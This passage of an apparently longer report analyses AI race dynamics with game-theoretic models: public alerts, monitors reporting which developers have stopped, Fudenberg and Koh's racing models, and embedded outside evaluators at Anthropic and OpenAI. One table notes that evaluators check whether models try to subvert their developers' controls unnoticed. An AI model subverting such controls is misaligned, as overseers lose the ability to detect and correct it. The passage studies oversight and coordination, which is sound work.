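
A public test can also stop a run without a chain of small releases. *Panics and Early Warnings* (Basak and Zhou, 2022) models a bank or country that a shock will hit at an uncertain future date. Investors can pull out at any time before then but cannot reverse the decision, and those who leave before a collapse do better than those who leave later. The authority announces in advance that it will soon issue a "timely disaster alert" if the bank or country is bound to fail, given its strength and the number of investors who have already left. If it issues no alert, the bank or country will survive provided nobody else leaves.

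For AI, the regime would be a slowdown already in place, and leaving it would mean racing again. The argument that everyone waits for the alert has three steps.

A developer that waits for the alert will follow it. If the alert sounds, the slowdown will fail, so the developer races. If the developer planned to race even when the alert stayed silent, it would have done better to race immediately, because waiting lowers its payoff.

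Second, the slowdown therefore holds whenever the alert stays silent. Everyone who waited for the alert then stays in the slowdown, and the rule for triggering the alert already accounts for those who did not wait.

Third, waiting is worthwhile if the alert comes soon enough. With the regime-change payoffs used earlier, slowing is worth 0.4 more than racing if the slowdown holds and 0.6 less if it fails. A developer that thinks the slowdown is 70 percent likely to fail would race in a one-shot game. If it waits for the alert instead, it gains 0.4 in the 30 percent of cases where the slowdown holds, and in the rest it starts racing a little late. Waiting is better if starting late lowers its payoff by less than about 0.17. A more pessimistic developer needs a shorter delay, but some delay is short enough for every developer, provided that each always sees some chance that its preferred action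 is wrong.

The alert saves every slowdown that would hold if nobody left, whereas the single verdict of Inostroza and Pavan must give up on some that could have succeeded. The alert also requires less reasoning from the players than a long chain does, since each need only be rational and believe that the others are. Basak and Zhou report that the policy remains optimal even if the authority cannot commit to it. They stress that many real early-warning systems measure only the strength of a bank or country, not how investors have already responded. A safety test that measures only danger has the same limitation. To serve as a disaster alert, it would have to be combined with a count of the developers that had gone back to racing.

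The alert works because players can choose to wait. If players move one after another in a fixed order, as creditors do when their loans mature on different dates, a single alert is not enough. In *Diffusing Coordination Risk*, Basak and Zhou (2020) study players who each move once without seeing what earlier players did, while a public test shows at regular intervals whether the regime is still viable. If the tests are frequent enough, nobody attacks a regime that has passed the latest one.

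The argument starts with the last group to move and works backwards. Suppose the players in this group think the number of further departures the slowdown can survive is equally likely to be anything from none to half of all players. If the group is a tenth of all players, the slowdown fails with a probability of at most 20 percent even if the whole group leaves. That is below the 40 percent at which these players would race, so they stay. The group before them can count on this and faces the same calculation. If each group were a quarter of all players, the probability of failure could reach 50 percent, and the argument would no longer show that players stay.

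### Training runs and national programmes

A promise to speak when a slowdown falters works only if the monitor notices early. In the calculation for a complete slowdown, the monitor reacted after one developer in a thousand had left, and the probability of high danger had to rise only from 12 to 13 percent. If the monitor reacts only after a fifth have left, the probability must reach about 24 percent before the remaining developers will stay regardless of what others do. Honest evidence can raise it that far at most half the time, compared with six times in seven for the rise to 13 percent. Detection may be much slower than the calculation assumes, because a developer can start a training run inside its own data centre without outsiders knowing, and a government can keep a national programme secret.

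Developers also need frequent chances to revise their plans. In the calculation that starts from a race, the favourable equilibrium survives after the wide alarm only if developers discount the future by less than one sixteenth over the average interval between these chances. A company that reconsiders its training plans four times a year could meet this condition while discounting the future by up to 25 percent a year. A government that reviews its programme every four years could discount it by only about 1.6 percent a year. Both probably discount it more heavily than that in a race where an early lead might decide the outcome.

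The model only partly fits AI development when it comes to reversibility. A company can usually pause a training run and resume it later, as the model assumes. Koh and his co-authors show that their policy also works when the desired action is irreversible, as a permanent halt would be. But in their model the gain from slowing depends on how many players are slowing now, not on what anyone did before. A developer that races for six months and then returns to slowing keeps the capabilities it has built, and a national programme keeps its data centres and trained staff. Rivals then have less reason to stay in the slowdown than the model assumes.

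The monitor also needs a stock of tests it has not yet run, each able to shift opinion slightly in either direction. If developers run the same tests themselves, they may learn that the danger is definitely not high, and the promise then has no effect. A public body that delayed safety tests to use them later might also face criticism.

The most serious difficulty may be the number of players. Koh and his co-authors extend the theorem to a finite number *N* of players, but the guarantee then requires the probability of high danger to exceed the threshold by a margin proportional to *N* to the power −1/9. This margin shrinks by only about 16 percent when going from one player to five, and by a factor of less than five when going from one to a million. The margin comes from the method of proof, so the policy might still work for a handful of developers, but the theorem does not show that it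 would.

Having few developers also helps. Basak and Zhou note that when finitely many players know the state and see every earlier move, backward induction leads them to the outcome they prefer. In the middle state of the running example, a developer that saw its rival slow down and could trust it not to reverse would slow down too. The first developer to move would then be choosing between a joint slowdown and a joint race, and would need no further news about the danger.

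## Reporting which developers have stopped

The monitors considered so far report on the danger or on whether a slowdown will hold, but developers must still work out what their rivals will do. A monitor could instead report what the rivals have done. On this view, developers need this information most, because each would slow down if it knew that the others had.

In the running example, suppose the monitor has published that the danger is middling. A decides first and cannot reverse its choice, and B then learns with probability *q* whether A has slowed. If B learns that A has slowed, B slows too, because doing so gains it 2. Suppose that if B learns nothing, it does what is worst for A and races, leaving A 3 worse off than in a joint race. The payoff table does not show how much A prefers a joint slowdown to a joint race, but the difference is 2 plus whatever a racing developer gains when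 its rival slows. If that gain is 4, a joint slowdown is worth 6 more to A than a joint race, so A slows if 6*q* exceeds 3(1 − *q*), that is, if *q* exceeds one third.

When the two choose without seeing each other, A has to be more than 60 percent sure that B will slow. The gain of 4 does not matter to that decision, because A's choice cannot affect B's. With reports, A's slowing can lead B to slow, so A counts the 4 as well. If *q* is above one third, slowing is the only equilibrium in the middle state, and the monitor guarantees the full 0.7 without private letters. This calculation, like the earlier ones for the running example, is not a published result. It also needs one developer that moves first and cannot reverse its choice.

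### A race that ends only when both firms stop

Fudenberg and Koh study a longer version of this problem in *Racing to Ruin*, which they wrote with AI companies in mind. Two firms advance their technology at the same constant speed until they choose to stop. They treat stopping as irreversible because a firm that had let its teams and infrastructure go might find it too costly to start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Developing the technology also risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

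This risk depends only on the more advanced of the two technologies. If one firm stops, the risk continues for as long as the other keeps developing. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears, and each firm keeps earning from what it has already built. Both firms know how the risk grows, but they may not know what the other is doing.

Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. The result depends on a ceiling, which Fudenberg and Koh define as how far a firm would go if its rival's technology were frozen at the same level as its own. Developing slightly longer raises all the firm's future profits by a small percentage but has a small probability of destroying them all. The firm continues while the percentage exceeds the probability, and the ceiling is the point where the two are equal.

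At the ceiling, a firm that is the last one running prefers to stop. So if both firms are running and one stops, its rival sees this and stops too. Either firm can therefore bring about a joint stop at any time. If a firm continues instead, it can do no better than if its rival had stayed frozen, and even then it would prefer to stop. So no equilibrium carries the technology past the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to any number of firms, each of which knows that those remaining will see it stop.

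One of their examples gives the ceiling a formula. Each firm earns a share of a prize. The prize grows at rate *b* with the firm's own technology, and *g* measures how strongly the share depends on being ahead. When the firms are level, a little more technology raises a firm's profit at the rate *b* + *g*/2. The disaster rate starts at *h* and grows at rate *k*. Setting the two rates equal gives

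ceiling = (1/*k*) log((*b* + *g*/2)/*h*).

With *b* = 0.3, *g* = 1, *h* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.4, profit grows at a rate of 0.8 when the firms are level. The disaster rate reaches 0.8, four times its starting value, when the technology is at about 3.5. A monopolist (a firm whose rival never left the starting point) would stop at about 1.9. This is a floor, because the last firm still running always has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist. If being ahead made no difference to the shares (*g* = 0), the floor and the ceiling would both be about 1.0.

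### What the guarantee excludes

The result establishes uniqueness in a narrower sense than the theorems about signal rules. In every equilibrium the firms eventually stop racing, but the result does not settle when. They may both stop at the ceiling, or they may stop at different times, both below it. In one equilibrium that always exists, one firm has the role of stopping first and picks its favourite date, knowing how the other will respond. With the numbers above, both firms stop at the ceiling in this equilibrium. When *g* is above about 1.8, they stop at different dates below it.

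Disaster is also still possible when an endless race is ruled out. With these numbers, the probability of disaster is about 78 percent by the time the firms reach the ceiling and about 44 percent by the time they reach the monopolist's stopping point. Without the guarantee, it could be 100 percent.

The ceiling depends on profits and on how dangerous the firms believe the technology to be, so news about the danger can lower it but better reports of conduct cannot. Suppose the true disaster rate, *h*, is 0.4, twice what the firms believe. If they run to the ceiling they have calculated, the probability of disaster is about 95 percent. If a monitor corrects their estimate, the ceiling falls from about 3.5 to 1.7 and the probability to about 63 percent. A monitor therefore has reason to report both the danger and the firms' conduct, so that the firms know where they ought to stop and each can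 rely on the other to stop there.

### When news of a stop arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. The news is always true, but it does not include when the rival stopped. Until the news arrives, the firm cannot tell whether its rival is still racing. The detection rate is the inverse of the average delay. No one in the model chooses this rate, so the idea that a monitor could set it is an inference.

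Until its stop is detected, the firm that stops first makes no technological progress while its rival does, and the danger continues. If detection takes long enough, stopping first is worse for the firm than racing forever against a rival that also races forever. Racing forever is therefore an equilibrium below a critical detection rate, although there may also be equilibria in which both firms stop.

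The paper's simplest case has a constant disaster rate of 1 a year, if the unit of time is a year. A firm's own progress raises its profit by 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 25 percent a year, and firms discount the future at 10 percent a year. These numbers violate the paper's condition that the discount rate exceed the growth of profits in a joint race, but the values below are still finite. Measured in years of current profit, racing forever is worth about 1.2, stopping without the rival ever noticing about 0.7, and a joint stop 10.

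Because a joint stop is worth so much more, even a small chance of reaching it makes stopping first worthwhile. The critical detection rate is one fifteenth per year, an average delay of 15 years. If firms discounted at 30 percent, the average delay would be 5 years. Delays this long would matter much less than the assumed dangers and profits, and nobody has measured either for a real developer.

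Above the critical rate, stopping first is better than racing forever, but each firm would still rather stop second. The game becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm waits for the other to stop. Faster detection makes waiting less tempting, because the firm that races longer gains only what it can earn before it learns that its rival has stopped. In the example, this gain is about 7.5 times the average delay in years, while each year that both firms continue lowers each firm's payoff by about 7.5. A firm that waits much longer than one average delay therefore loses more than it can gain.

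For the general model, Fudenberg and Koh prove that if detection is fast enough, the race stops in finite time in every equilibrium, and the expected overshoot past the ceiling is of the order of the average delay. The proof assumes that, far into the race, the harm a racing rival does never fades away, and that both this harm and the disaster rate stay bounded.

The phrase "of the order of" allows for a large constant. In the example, the formula guarantees that the expected overshoot is at most about five months if the average delay is a week, and about 16 days if it is a day. The true overshoot may be much smaller, but the theorem does not prove this.

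### A rival that may never stop

So far each firm has been sure that its rival responds to incentives. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival may be a type that never stops. There are now two ways to end the race, and each requires something different of a firm.

If the firms agree to stop at the same moment, each is tempted to keep racing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. Fast detection strengthens that temptation because checking takes less time. If instead one firm stops first and counts on the other to follow, fast detection helps, because a rival that is willing to follow will do so sooner.

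Because of the two effects, the possible equilibria depend on how much a firm trusts its rival. With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, stopping together at once and racing forever are both equilibria. With high trust, a firm prefers to stop first if its rival is too likely to hold out, which limits how often two willing firms can race forever in any equilibrium. The table applies the paper's formulas to the same example, for a firm that gives its rival an 8.3 percent chance of being willing to stop.

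| Average delay before news of a stop | Trust below which every equilibrium is an endless race | Trust above which endless racing is limited | Outcome at 8.3 percent trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30.1% | Stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria |
| 1 year | 11.1% | 11.1% | Every equilibrium is an endless race |
| 3 months | 6.3% | 6.3% | Two willing firms race forever with a probability of at most 56% |

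Cutting the reporting delay from four years to one eliminates the equilibrium in which the firms stop together, because each would rather wait and see whether the others have stopped. If the delay is only three months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and the firms can stop one after the other.

When the delay falls from four years to one, a monitor that counts on the firms to settle on a good equilibrium loses the slowdown it was hoping for. A monitor that plans for the worst equilibrium is no worse off, because racing forever was already an equilibrium.

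Fast detection cannot make up for very low trust. In this example, a firm that sees less than a 4.7 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop will race, even if it would learn of a stop immediately. If the disaster rate were 0.6 a year instead of 1, the threshold would be about 13 percent. Both thresholds are low because racing is so dangerous in this example.

The limit on endless racing also applies only when both firms are willing to stop. If a firm is right that its rival has only an 8 percent chance of being willing, the race usually continues whatever the monitor reports. The limit is much more useful when trust is higher. If each firm gives the other a 50 percent chance of being willing and the delay is three months, the probability that two willing firms race forever is less than half a percent.

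### If a pause can be undone

These results depend heavily on stops being irreversible. A rival that sees another firm stop permanently knows that the firm will never catch up or overtake it, and that the remaining danger comes only from its own development. A pause that a company can end next month offers less assurance.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the other paper by Fudenberg and Koh, lets firms change speed at any time, and reports of conduct achieve less in that setting. Suppose that firms discount at 30 percent a year, that a firm's own progress raises its profit at 20 percent and its rival's progress lowers it at 10 percent, and that safety research advances at half a firm's top speed. Suppose also that the disaster rate is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety. If that rate is between 5 and 10 percent a year, pacing and racing are both equilibria even when each firm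 sees the other's every move. If one firm visibly slows down, its rival may keep racing, and the firm that slowed then gains nothing lasting. In a similar example from the paper, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3396 per unit of initial profit from slowing until its rival catches up and then racing again, compared with 0.3448 from racing throughout.

Delay makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build a lead unseen. In the middle range of danger, pacing is an equilibrium only if the delay before deployment is below a critical length. That length rises with the danger, and with the numbers just given it is about five months at a disaster rate of 5.5 percent a year, 2.7 years at 7.5 percent and 8.7 years at 9.5 percent. Joint racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay, so in this range faster reports can make pacing an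 equilibrium but not the only one, which in the terms used for signal rules is permissive rather than unique implementation.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a third-party evaluator working inside a company, such as METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, could shorten the delay. Outside evaluators have had little such access. Until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). In those cases, the delay in Fudenberg and Koh's model would have lasted for nearly all of internal development.

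In September 2026, Anthropic committed to stronger independent assessment, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, pledged that his company would do the same. Anthropic has gone further in carrying this out. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six-member team has company hardware and office space. The team does not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

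OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The table lists what the evaluators at both companies examine.

| Company | Evaluator | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | The company's risks, including how much AI speeds up its research |
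| Anthropic | SecureBio | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the monitoring of models |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of the company's own alignment tests |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

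These assignments concern danger and safeguards. None includes reporting whether the company has slowed or stopped, which the theory treats as a separate kind of news. The evaluators could still be well placed to report this, because they already work inside the companies.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to this kind of reporting, since it assesses how fast a company's research is moving. It says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic said the confidential details could help other developers move faster. Reporting on which developers have stopped would face the same obstacle, since a company in a race has good reason to withhold a detailed account of its progress from rivals.

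A report that a company has stopped would reveal much less. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns only that its rival has stopped. Past the ceiling, a firm that learns this wants to stop too, regardless of the level its rival reached, so the report doesn't need to include that level. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, so companies might also allow a verdict as brief as "stopped", though none has agreed to this.

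A report that a developer has stopped would have to cover the whole company. An evaluator with access to one training run can confirm that the run has ended, but not that the company has no others. OpenAI's terms for outside assessors are narrow in this respect. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor can see the company's internal messages and that only two of the four assessor organisations seem free to talk to its staff. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

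Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement does not meet Altman's pledge. He quotes Apollo Research's terms, under which it may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. That right would also be valuable in reporting which developers have stopped. In the model, a firm that hears nothing about a rival cannot tell whether the rival is still racing or has stopped without being reported. An evaluator that could announce a company's refusal to confirm a stop would remove part of this ambiguity.

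The evaluators' schedules fit the theory less well. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit, and Apollo Research's lasts four months. A company could resume development the day after a visit ended, so if a stop is reversible, an evaluator needs to stay for as long as it is meant to last. The companies also choose their own evaluators. A rival that doubts the evaluators' independence might discount a favourable report, which would leave it in much the same position as having no report.

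It is harder to establish whether states have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but these evaluators work at two American companies, by invitation, and a government running a secret programme would have no reason to admit anyone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites plans by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues and by the AI Futures Project that rely on force instead of access, sustaining cooperation through the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres. Even then, each side would need to know what the other is running. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, which suggests they do not think the tools exist yet.

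## Is the AI race a coordination problem?

Every signal rule considered so far requires some level of danger at which a developer would slow down if it knew its rivals would too. Many writers on AI policy doubt that such a level exists. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which argued in 2025 that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international treaty on safety seemed fanciful. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, quotes his remark and disputes it. If racing is better for each player whatever the others do, the problem is not one of coordination, and better announcements will not solve it.

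### If racing pays whatever others do

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would rather slow together than race together. If a row of the three-state table is a prisoner's dilemma, both gains from slowing in that row are negative. A developer that receives a message averages the gains in the table, weighting each combination of danger and rival's choice by how likely it now thinks that combination is. If every gain is negative, any weighted average is negative too, so the developer races after every message and slowing is not an equilibrium under any signal rule. Private letters and well-timed public statements fail too, because they change only the weights.

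The objection rules out signals altogether only if racing is the better choice at every level of danger that the players consider possible, including the worst that a monitor could honestly report. Suppose that in the middle state a developer loses 1 by slowing alongside its rival, instead of gaining 2, and the other rows stay the same. The middle state is then a prisoner's dilemma, but a monitor can still recommend slowing in the high state and in five sixths of the middle cases, which permits a slowdown with probability 0.6. The expected gain of 5 × 0.1 from the high state just offsets the expected loss of 1 × 0.5 from the middle one. Numbered letters can still guarantee a slowdown with a probability of just under 0.275, compared with 0.7 in the original example.

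The argument also assumes that each player chooses once. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms that can respond to each other may keep to a joint slowdown because breaking it would start a permanent race. Otherwise the payoffs have to change, for example through penalties or payments.

### If the players would rather race together

In a prisoner's dilemma, every player prefers joint slowing to joint racing, but a company that expects to win the AI race may not, since it could lose its lead in a joint slowdown.

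The three-state table is compatible with such a preference. Suppose a developer gets 0 by slowing whatever its rival does, −2 by racing alone and +3 by racing alongside its rival, perhaps because each one's progress helps the other. Its gain from slowing is then +2 if its rival slows and −3 if its rival races, as in the middle state. The private letters would again guarantee a joint slowdown, and each developer would be 3 worse off than in a joint race. A monitor could justify that result only by pointing to harm that the developers leave out of their calculations, such as the danger to everyone else. The developers would also have good reason to get rid of the monitor.

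*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that all countries prefer coordinated restraint to a race. Because nobody knows who will win and everyone bears the risk, even current leaders should expect an uncoordinated race to leave them worse off. This argument is persuasive when the players' chances are roughly even, but less so for a player that is confident of winning and thinks the danger is small.

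### How dangerous racing has to be

The LessWrong post gives a simple way to find where the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Winning is worth 1, losing −1 and a disaster −9 to each player. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it always succeeds, but its system causes a disaster with probability *p*. If both build, each is equally likely to win, and the winner's system causes a disaster with the same probability.

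A player that races alone expects a payoff of (1 − *p*) − 9*p*, or 1 − 10*p*. Its rival, which slows, expects −(1 − *p*) − 9*p*, or −1 − 8*p*. When both race, each is equally likely to win or lose, so those payoffs cancel out and each player expects −9*p*.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from slowing | 0 | −1 − 8*p* |
| Payoff from racing | 1 − 10*p* | −9*p* |
| Gain from slowing | 10*p* − 1 | *p* − 1 |

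For any positive *p*, a player gains more from slowing when the rival also slows, so the players' choices are strategic complements. Joint slowing is an equilibrium if 10*p* − 1 is at least zero, meaning the danger *p* is at least 10 percent. Below 10 percent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

Above 10 percent, joint racing is also an equilibrium. The risk-dominant choice is the better one for a developer that gives its rival even odds of slowing. That developer's gain from slowing is half the sum of 10*p* − 1 and *p* − 1, which is positive only when *p* exceeds 2/11, or about 18 percent. (This threshold, like the others below that the post does not give, is calculated from the post's payoffs and is not a published result.) Between 10 and 18 percent, a developer slows only if it is more than 50 percent sure that its rival will slow. When *p* is 12 percent, it needs to be about 81 percent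 sure. When *p* is 15.6 percent, as in the middle state of the running example, it needs to be 60 percent sure.

According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, have both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more. With these payoffs, someone who puts that probability between 10 and 18 percent faces a coordination problem in which racing is the safer choice.

News about the danger can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. Suppose *p* is 2 percent with probability three quarters and 30 percent otherwise. The average is 9 percent, so without news nobody has reason to slow even if the rival does. If a monitor publishes the true figure, joint slowing becomes an equilibrium a quarter of the time. The monitor can do better by recommending slowing whenever *p* is 30 percent and in just under five sixths of the other cases. The average danger after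 that recommendation is just over 10 percent, which is enough to make joint slowing an equilibrium, and the monitor recommends slowing with a probability of almost 0.875. Making slowing risk-dominant requires an average above 18 percent, which limits the probability to just under 0.44.

No signal rule, including private letters, can guarantee a slowdown in this model. A player that slows while its rival races loses 1 − *p*, which is positive unless disaster is certain. There is therefore no state in which slowing is strictly dominant, and it is always an equilibrium for both players to race throughout. Showing that the race is a coordination problem removes the sceptics' objection to permissive implementation, but it does not settle whether anyone would slow alone.

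### Which assumptions move the thresholds

The 10 percent threshold depends on how bad a disaster is compared with how good winning is, and it falls to 1 percent if a disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good. The post concludes that fear of a rival's victory cannot turn a coordination problem back into a prisoner's dilemma, because the cost of losing the race does not affect this threshold. That is correct, but the cost of losing does affect the threshold for risk dominance, because a player that slows alone is certain to lose unless disaster strikes. The table shows how both thresholds change with the payoffs.

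| Change to the post's numbers | Joint slowing is an equilibrium above | Slowing is risk-dominant above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 18% |
| Losing costs nothing | 10% | 14% |
| Losing costs 4 instead of 1 | 10% | 28% |
| Winning and losing both matter twice as much | 18% | 31% |
| A disaster costs 99 instead of 9 | 1% | 2% |
| Joint slowing is worth 0.5 to each player | 5% | 14% |
| Joint slowing is worth −0.5 to each player | 15% | 23% |

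The row in which winning and losing matter twice as much is a problem for a monitor of AI, because a test that shows a system to be dangerous often shows it to be powerful as well. If a report raises the players' estimate of *p* from 12 to 17 percent but also convinces them that the prize is twice as large, joint slowing stops being an equilibrium. A monitor that wants a slowdown would have to report the danger without drawing attention to the system's power.

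The last two rows concern what a joint slowdown is worth. It may be worth more than zero if it leads to safe AI later, or less if somebody outside the agreement carries on and wins, which is the worry about proposals that cover American companies but not Chinese ones.

The post also assumes that the danger is the same whether one player races or both do, but competition might lead players to cut corners. Let *p* be the danger when one player races and *p*′ the danger when both do. The gain from slowing against a racing rival becomes 9*p*′ − 8*p* − 1. This is smaller than 10*p* − 1, the gain when the rival slows, only if *p*′ is less than 2*p*, so the choices are no longer strategic complements if competition more than doubles the danger. For example, if *p* is 8 percent and *p*′ is 20 percent, a player gains 0.16 by slowing if its rival races and loses 0.2 by slowing if its rival slows. Each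 would want to race only if the other did not. The results on private letters, which assume complements, would not apply.

Unequal chances of winning can also make a player prefer racing. For example, a player who would win a joint race 80 percent of the time prefers joint racing to joint slowing if *p* is below about 6 percent. Joint slowing is not an equilibrium at that level anyway, so within this model a monitor never makes slowing an equilibrium against the players' wishes.

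### What it means to slow

In the post, a player that slows gives up on winning. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a country that pauses keeps developing AI with maximum safety precautions and may still win. A country that races is faster, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system. The paper's other variables are the leader's advantage, the gap in value between winning and losing, the uncertainty about what it takes to win, and the harm *C* from an uncontrolled system, measured on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

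With equally matched countries, a winner that takes everything and low uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the paper's formulas imply that both countries race whatever the other does if *C* is below about 1.6, and both pause whatever the other does if it is above about 8.9. In between, joint pausing and joint racing are both equilibria, and the paper calls this the world of "Trust". The post's model would put the lower threshold at about 2.3 on the same scale, because it assumes that a lone racer always wins, while in the paper a lone racer wins only 82 percent of the time. The upper threshold exists because a country that pauses alone still wins the other 18 percent of the time, and does so safely. Whether slowing alone can ever be a country's best choice therefore depends heavily on whether slowing means stopping or working more carefully.

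If one country has a clear lead, the coordination problem can disappear. Suppose the leader wins 80 percent of the time when both countries make the same choice. The leader then pauses whatever the laggard does if *C* is above about 2.9, and the laggard joins a pausing leader if *C* is above about 3.1. Above 3.1, joint pausing is the only equilibrium. Between the two figures, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which the paper calls "Subversion". Below 2.9, both race, because the laggard races whatever the leader does. The leader would still pause if the laggard did, unless *C* is almost zero. An even race needs a much higher *C* than an uneven one to guarantee a pause.

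The paper treats the cost *C* as an objective fact that both countries know. A monitor would operate where the countries hold different beliefs about the cost and about each other's beliefs, a case the paper leaves to future work.

### How much a small lead is worth

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) lets each player choose how loosely to restrain its technology, instead of choosing only between slowing and racing. A catastrophe follows if the loosest choice exceeds some unknown limit. Otherwise, looser restraints give a player a better chance of winning, and a parameter α sets how much better. A player that sets its restraints 10 percent looser than its only rival wins 57 percent of the time if α is 3 and 95 percent if α is 30.

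A player stricter than the loosest one hurts its own chances of winning without making anyone safer, so in every equilibrium where players don't randomise, they all choose the same level of restraint. No restraint at all is always an equilibrium, and safer equilibria exist only if a small lead is not too valuable. In Polborn's example, two players value winning at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe. The safest equilibrium carries a 7 percent chance of catastrophe if α is 3 and a 42 percent chance if α is 30. For a high enough α, the sceptics are right that no restraint is the only equilibrium, however little the players value winning compared with avoiding catastrophe.

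Polborn mentions that if the players moved one after another, only the safest of the simultaneous game's equilibria would remain. This way of avoiding the bad equilibria resembles reports of conduct.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, also find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads are decisive. In their model, two countries divide their effort between safety and performance, and the chance of a safe outcome equals the winner's safety level, from 0 to 1. In the simplest case, neither knows how capable it is, and capabilities are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. If the slightest lead decides the race and a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, each country chooses a safety level of one half, so the race ends in disaster half the time. If a rival's safe victory is instead worth half as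 much as one's own, both choose full safety.

Their model has one symmetric equilibrium under each of the information conditions they study, so a monitor would have no other symmetric equilibrium to rule out. Information still affects the danger, because countries that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety to win. The second effect outweighs the first only when small leads are highly decisive. This matters for a monitor of AI because a published test of dangerous capabilities also shows who is ahead.

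### How many players, and does fear help?

Whether a monitor is better off facing two developers or ten depends on the model. In Polborn's example with α at 3, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium falls from 7 percent with two players to under 3 percent with ten, because a slight advantage is less likely to beat nine rivals than one. But in a later paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that having more firms raises the danger. They study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do. The industry's resources are fixed, and dividing them among more firms shifts them towards speed. The results differ because in the earlier model loosening restraints takes no resources and every player has a product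 to compete with, while in the later one firms race to be first.

In the later model, firms in a crowded enough market race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe affects a firm whether or not it races, so it may as well race and hope to win. The model also implies that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, as a coordinated slowdown requires, and all of them can end up better off.

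Most of these models assume that greater danger makes cooperation easier. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. They tend to accelerate if the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of haste. If the risk is larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China that ends in mutual sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse. Only adding shared existential risks as well, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

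*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contradicts them. In its model of a race with a very large prize for the winner and little for anyone else, racing is the only rational strategy, and a higher risk of catastrophe widens the conditions under which players deploy a system despite expecting a loss. The post's payoffs suggest how fear can fail to restrain a player. If the rival is racing, the player faces a disaster of the same size whether or not it slows, so most of the danger cancels out when it compares the two options. The optimists and this paper differ mainly on whether a player believes that its own restraint could lead to a world in which nobody builds the dangerous system. If the player doesn't believe this, a monitor's alarms achieve nothing and might even do harm.

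The table sets the models side by side.

| Model | Does slowing become more attractive when rivals slow? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | Yes, at any danger above zero | Two equilibria above 10 percent danger, and only racing below it |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | Yes, for evenly matched countries | Racing, two equilibria or pausing, as the cost of lost control rises |
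| Polborn | Largely, because players match the least restrained | Many equilibria, unless small leads are very decisive |
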